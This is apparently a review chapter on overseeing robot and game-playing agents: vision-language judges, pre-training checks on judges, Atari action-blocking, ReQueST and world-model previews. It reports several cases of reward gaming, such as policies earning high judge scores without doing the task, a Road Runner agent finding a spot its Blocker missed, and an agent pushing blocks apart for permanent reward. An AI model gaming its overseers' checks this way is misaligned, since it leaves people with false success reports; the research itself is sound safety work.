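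Knowing the judge's beliefs isn't always enough to work out what the judge values. In the example, the trusting judge rates a hidden ball at 0.8. This fits a person who values a hidden grasp at 1 and covering the ball without grasping it at 0. It also fits a person who values them at 0.75 and 1, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The second person would want the hand to cover the ball. Ruling this out requires assuming that people care about whether the hand holds the ball and not about whether they can see it. Lang and Forré build in such assumptions by describing both beliefs and values in terms of features, such as "the ball is held".

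Lang and colleagues tested the approach on four toy problems about installing software, giving the algorithm the exact beliefs of a simulated judge. The approach found the best policy in three, while the standard method found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the feedback in that case didn't determine what the judge wanted. Real judges' beliefs are harder to specify and differ from person to person. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to approximate them, but their paper is theoretical, so the idea is far from use on a robot.

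### Automatic judges

Software can judge far more attempts than people can. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them with real robots. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Models did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between small parts, no model exceeded 0.60. In ambiguous cases, the models tended to call the attempt a success.

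Five of the models were built to detect robot failures, and they did worse than every general model except the smallest. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Part of the problem is that the decisive detail occupies only a few dozen pixels. When Navasardyan and colleagues had the model pick out the relevant region and judge a crop of it, balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points. On the assembly tasks, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

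An accuracy of 0.77 is especially inadequate early in training. Suppose a policy succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts and the detector classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly. It approves 77 successes and 207 failures, so almost three quarters of its approvals are wrong. Once the policy succeeds 90% of the time, about 97% of the same detector's approvals are correct.

That calculation assumes random errors, but training pushes a policy toward whatever the judge overrates. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch on 40 tasks, mostly simulated, using a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. Policies reached 50% success on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on five with Gemini. Most of the other policies received high estimates without doing the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward for assembling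 a nut rose throughout training, although the policy never succeeded.

Schroeder and colleagues trained their own judge on robot videos that included mistakes and reversals, and it led to 50% success on 24 tasks. When they trained it on expert videos alone, policies exploited it far more. As with the other models, some of the judge's recurring errors still came from an incomplete view of the scene.

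Other fixes address particular errors. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), a model trained for robotics gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy was meant to rest. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if the judging model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives. A stricter threshold removes wrong "yes" verdicts that have a low probability, but not those that have a high one. Judging continuous video may catch more slips and spills than judging still images. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that their video model places a frame in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

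### Testing a judge before training

A false success can spread even if the judge slightly prefers the real thing. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Each outcome's share is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets how closely the policy stays to the original, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%. With $\beta=0.5$, a made-up version of the robot hand would change like this:

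| Outcome | Reward | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | 1.0 | 5% | 16% |
| Apparent grasp | 0.9 | 15% | 40% |
| Obvious miss | 0.1 | 80% | 43% |

Real grasps triple, so the success rate looks encouraging, but false grasps grow to 40% of attempts. Overall accuracy can also hide this problem. In the drawer task, the reward model Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high because most failures were obvious.

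This suggests a test that researchers can run before training. They record the initial policy's attempts, label the outcomes and score every attempt with the proposed judge. If a type of false success scores above the average of the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The test was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In a task with coloured cubes, the test flagged one of three arrangements, and in that arrangement the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%.

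The test needs labels for 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run, so people could label them by hand. But the test covers only failures that the initial policy produces and that the labellers can recognise. If the labellers watch through the same camera as the judge, they will count the apparent grasps as real ones.

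## Judging actions before they happen

Judging an action after it happens cannot prevent it from injuring someone or wrecking the robot. A supervisor who takes over a running policy may also intervene too late, after the dangerous movement has begun. Several projects have therefore asked people to judge actions before they happen, by checking each action the policy proposes, a generated video of what might follow, or a picture of the planned movement.

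### Blocking actions in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person check every action a learning agent proposed in three Atari video games before it took effect. The games ran slowly enough to allow this. If an action would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty.

The researchers defined a catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and dying on the first level in *Road Runner*. A person can prevent all of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in *Pong* would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

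After up to 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold to avoid letting catastrophic actions through, even if that meant blocking some safe ones. The Blocker then replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, agents with oversight caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In *Road Runner*, oversight reduced the death rate from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

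The Blocker has to stay in place permanently. In a comparison, agents that received large penalties for catastrophes, but whose actions were not blocked after the human phase, never completely stopped causing them. In *Pong*, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%.

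*Road Runner* was harder because an agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise this position. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

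#### The cost of waiting for mistakes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

$$C=t\,\rho\,N,$$

where $t$ is the time per decision, $N$ the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ the number of actions the person has to check to find one. For *Pong*, this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours.

The figure of 166 is low because a new agent constantly makes mistakes. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days, so supervision takes longer the better the agent is. The researchers estimate that *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has ledges in many different rooms, would require at least a year of watching.

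### Generating the dangerous cases

ReQueST avoids the wait by generating examples of danger. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe four steps:

1. A computer trains a world model on recordings, so that it can predict what follows each action.
2. It uses the world model to generate imagined trajectories, which are short sequences of behaviour that never took place.
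3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the computer trains a reward model on the labels.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the person is satisfied. Only then does the agent act, choosing actions by their predicted consequences and rewards.

Random trajectories would waste the person's time, so the computer searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

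where $J$ measures how informative a label would be, $p$ is how plausible the world model finds the trajectory, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Suppose an ordinary drive has $J=0.1$ and a log probability of −2, while a wild swerve has 0.6 and −6. With $\lambda=0.1$ they score −0.1 and 0, so the person sees the swerve. With $\lambda=0.2$ they score −0.3 and −0.6, so the person sees the ordinary drive. A low $\lambda$ finds stranger cases, but some may be too strange for a person to interpret.

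ReQueST uses four versions of $J$, each for a different gap in the reward model:

- Uncertainty: several reward networks disagree about the trajectory, so a label is likely to change their predictions. In a navigation task with a goal and a trap, these trajectories clustered around the edges of both.
- High predicted reward: if the person dislikes what the reward model scores highly, they have found a delusion before any agent could exploit it. In the navigation task, an early reward model gave high scores to positions far beyond the goal, and labels of "neutral" corrected it.
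- Low predicted reward: these trajectories supply unsafe examples, which ordinary recordings rarely contain. In a car-racing game they showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible, and leaving them out hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind.
- Novelty: the trajectory differs from everything labelled so far. This helps early on, when the networks' disagreement is a poor guide to what they don't know.

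In the navigation task, the agent started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, next to the trap, during testing. With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods collected labels only on behaviour in the training environment, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The task was designed to expose this weakness. When agents were tested from the training corner, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives.

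These experiments also simplified the problem in other ways. A program with access to the true rewards supplied the labels. The researchers wrote the navigation task's world model by hand, and the car-racing model learned from random driving, which would be unacceptable with a real car.

### Apples beside a cliff

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the program with people and the random driving with careful exploration. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena, seeing only what was in front of it. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

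Twenty contractors explored the arenas for eight hours each, with instructions to go everywhere but never fall. They produced about 15,000 recordings for the world model. One contractor then spent ten hours drawing reward curves over 700 imagined clips. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 had unusually high or low predicted rewards.

The trained agent ate two apples per episode on average. An agent acting at random ate one and fell in about half its episodes. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which received the true rewards, ate all three but fell more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the arena. Mistakes by the contractors caused all of its remaining falls during training. Repeating the process without the recordings of those falls did not significantly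 change the trained agent's safety.

In another version, the distance between two red blocks determined the standard agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward, and largely ignored the apples. Only ReQueST produced agents that could do the task.

When people labelled clips as good, neutral or unsafe instead of drawing curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten. The agent compared 128 imagined futures each time it planned, and 15 seconds of play took about 15 minutes on 50 machines.

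### What the person has to see

ReQueST and its follow-up assume a person can recognise danger from a picture. This assumption holds at a cliff edge, where the agent visibly gets closer before it falls. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, a situation that looks safe until the gripper opens.

Both also assume that the world model predicts consequences accurately. If the model shows solid floor beyond the edge of the arena, even a careful judge will approve a step that makes the agent fall off. In the apple experiment, apples appeared and disappeared in the predictions, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to draw a reward of zero if a clip was too blurry to understand. Zero also meant "nothing of interest here", so a fall hidden by the blur would have counted as harmless.

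In principle, people could approve a finished agent by watching it inside the world model. Rahtz and colleagues found their models too inaccurate for this, and they chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the actual arena. With a real robot, those tests would bring back the risk the method is meant to avoid.

### Showing the planned movement

A system can show a user the robot's planned path without predicting its consequences. *ERUPT* (2025), a toolkit for extended-reality headsets, shows a virtual robot following the path. The user can walk around the virtual robot to check for obstacles, and the real robot moves only when the user tells it to.

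*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a person check a policy's planned movement without a robot. The person carries a gripper with a phone attached, and the phone sends its camera image to the policy. The phone's screen then shows the planned movement as a trail of virtual coins in the real scene. If the trail leads to the wrong block, the person demonstrates the right movement with the gripper, and the policy updates within minutes.

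The researchers compared RoboPocket with DAgger on a real robot in a block-sorting task, using 50 corrections for each method. RoboPocket's policy scored 0.91 and DAgger's 0.88 over 20 trials each, too small a difference to rank them. But a correction took an average of 56 seconds with RoboPocket and 92 with DAgger. In another experiment, four people, each in a different room, gave 12 corrections apiece, and the score in the most difficult room rose from 0.42 to 0.82.

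All ten participants in a user study said the preview helped them find the policy's mistakes. The researchers found that non-experts' recordings covered a similar range of situations to their own, but did not compare policies trained on the two sets of recordings. They also note that a path can't show errors of force or friction. For example, the path may lead to the right spot on a cup, but the cup may still slip out of the gripper.

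#### Is it the preview that helps?

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, tested previews on a moving robot arm. A headset shows the next 1.5 seconds of planned movement, updated every half second, and the operator takes over if it looks wrong. The policy keeps proposing movements while the person steers. This yields pairs that start from the same situation: the proposal $A^-$ that the person rejected, and the movement $A^+$ that the robot made instead. Training adds the penalty

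$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\ell(A^-)-\ell(A^+)]\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula, $\ell$ is how badly the policy predicts a movement, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the comparison. The penalty shrinks as the policy comes to favour the correction over its own proposal.

With five episodes of corrections per condition, average success was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. On a larger pretrained model, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%. But HG-DAgger had neither the preview nor the new penalty. The researchers also tested the two separately on policies with few demonstrations. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rates were:

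| Corrections | Plain imitation | Training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 37% | 31% |
| With preview | 40% | 54% |
| Mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

The preview made little difference to plain imitation but a large difference to training on pairs. The bottom row makes this result harder to interpret, because imitating a mixture of corrections worked almost as well as the full method, while training on pairs from the same mixture nearly failed. Each figure covers 100 test attempts, but every policy learned from only five correction episodes, so a few unusual episodes could have had a large effect.

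Previews had a clearer effect on style. Policies trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong. Corrections that begin after an error teach the policy to recover, which it may then do even when there is no error.

Previews can also block the user's view. In a six-person pilot for *ReachVox* (2025), a cloud of semi-transparent robot poses helped people judge where the arm would be but covered important parts of the scene. The researchers left this display out of their main study.

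### Rehearsals in generated video

World models have improved greatly since the apple experiment. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a video generator adapted to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show. People scored the attempts in eight-second generated videos as successes or failures, and the researchers compared the scores with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight policies accurately on familiar tasks, though it predicted success rates lower than the real ones. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did badly and were hard to tell apart.

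The team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. These examples do not show how many dangers the simulator would miss. The simulator still simulated contact and small objects poorly, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

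For someone deciding whether to approve a policy, the worst error a world model can make is to show a failure as a success. *GroundedDream* (2026) found this error in two world models, which overestimated success most for the weakest policies. Models trained mainly on successful demonstrations have few examples of failure to learn from. In *DreamTrue* (2026), people labelled videos from a baseline model that often showed failed grasps as completed. Further training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. World models can also underestimate success. A comparison model in *PrimeSim* (2026) underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points, whereas PrimeSim ranked all eight policies correctly.

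The best predictions now come close to the results of real trials. The world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which also learned from failures, predicted the success rates of six RoboArena policies with a correlation of 0.98. However, GPT-5 rather than people judged the videos, and the model received each policy's actions in advance. Errors in generated images can mislead a policy that has to react to them.

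An accurate success rate also doesn't guarantee that the videos show the right failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested this separately for planning and execution failures. One model's estimates correlated at 0.35 with the true frequency of planning failures but at −0.09 with that of execution failures. A person watching its videos could therefore worry about the wrong weakness. *PiL-World* (2026) measures reliability more directly by having judges mark the first obviously false frame, which shows how much of a video can be trusted.

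Training inside a world model makes such errors more dangerous, because the policy can learn to exploit them. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot had to pick up a box. In the generated video, the box slid towards the robot's hand while the hand stayed at a distance. To correct the world model, the researchers ran the faulty policy on the real robot and trained the model on the recordings.
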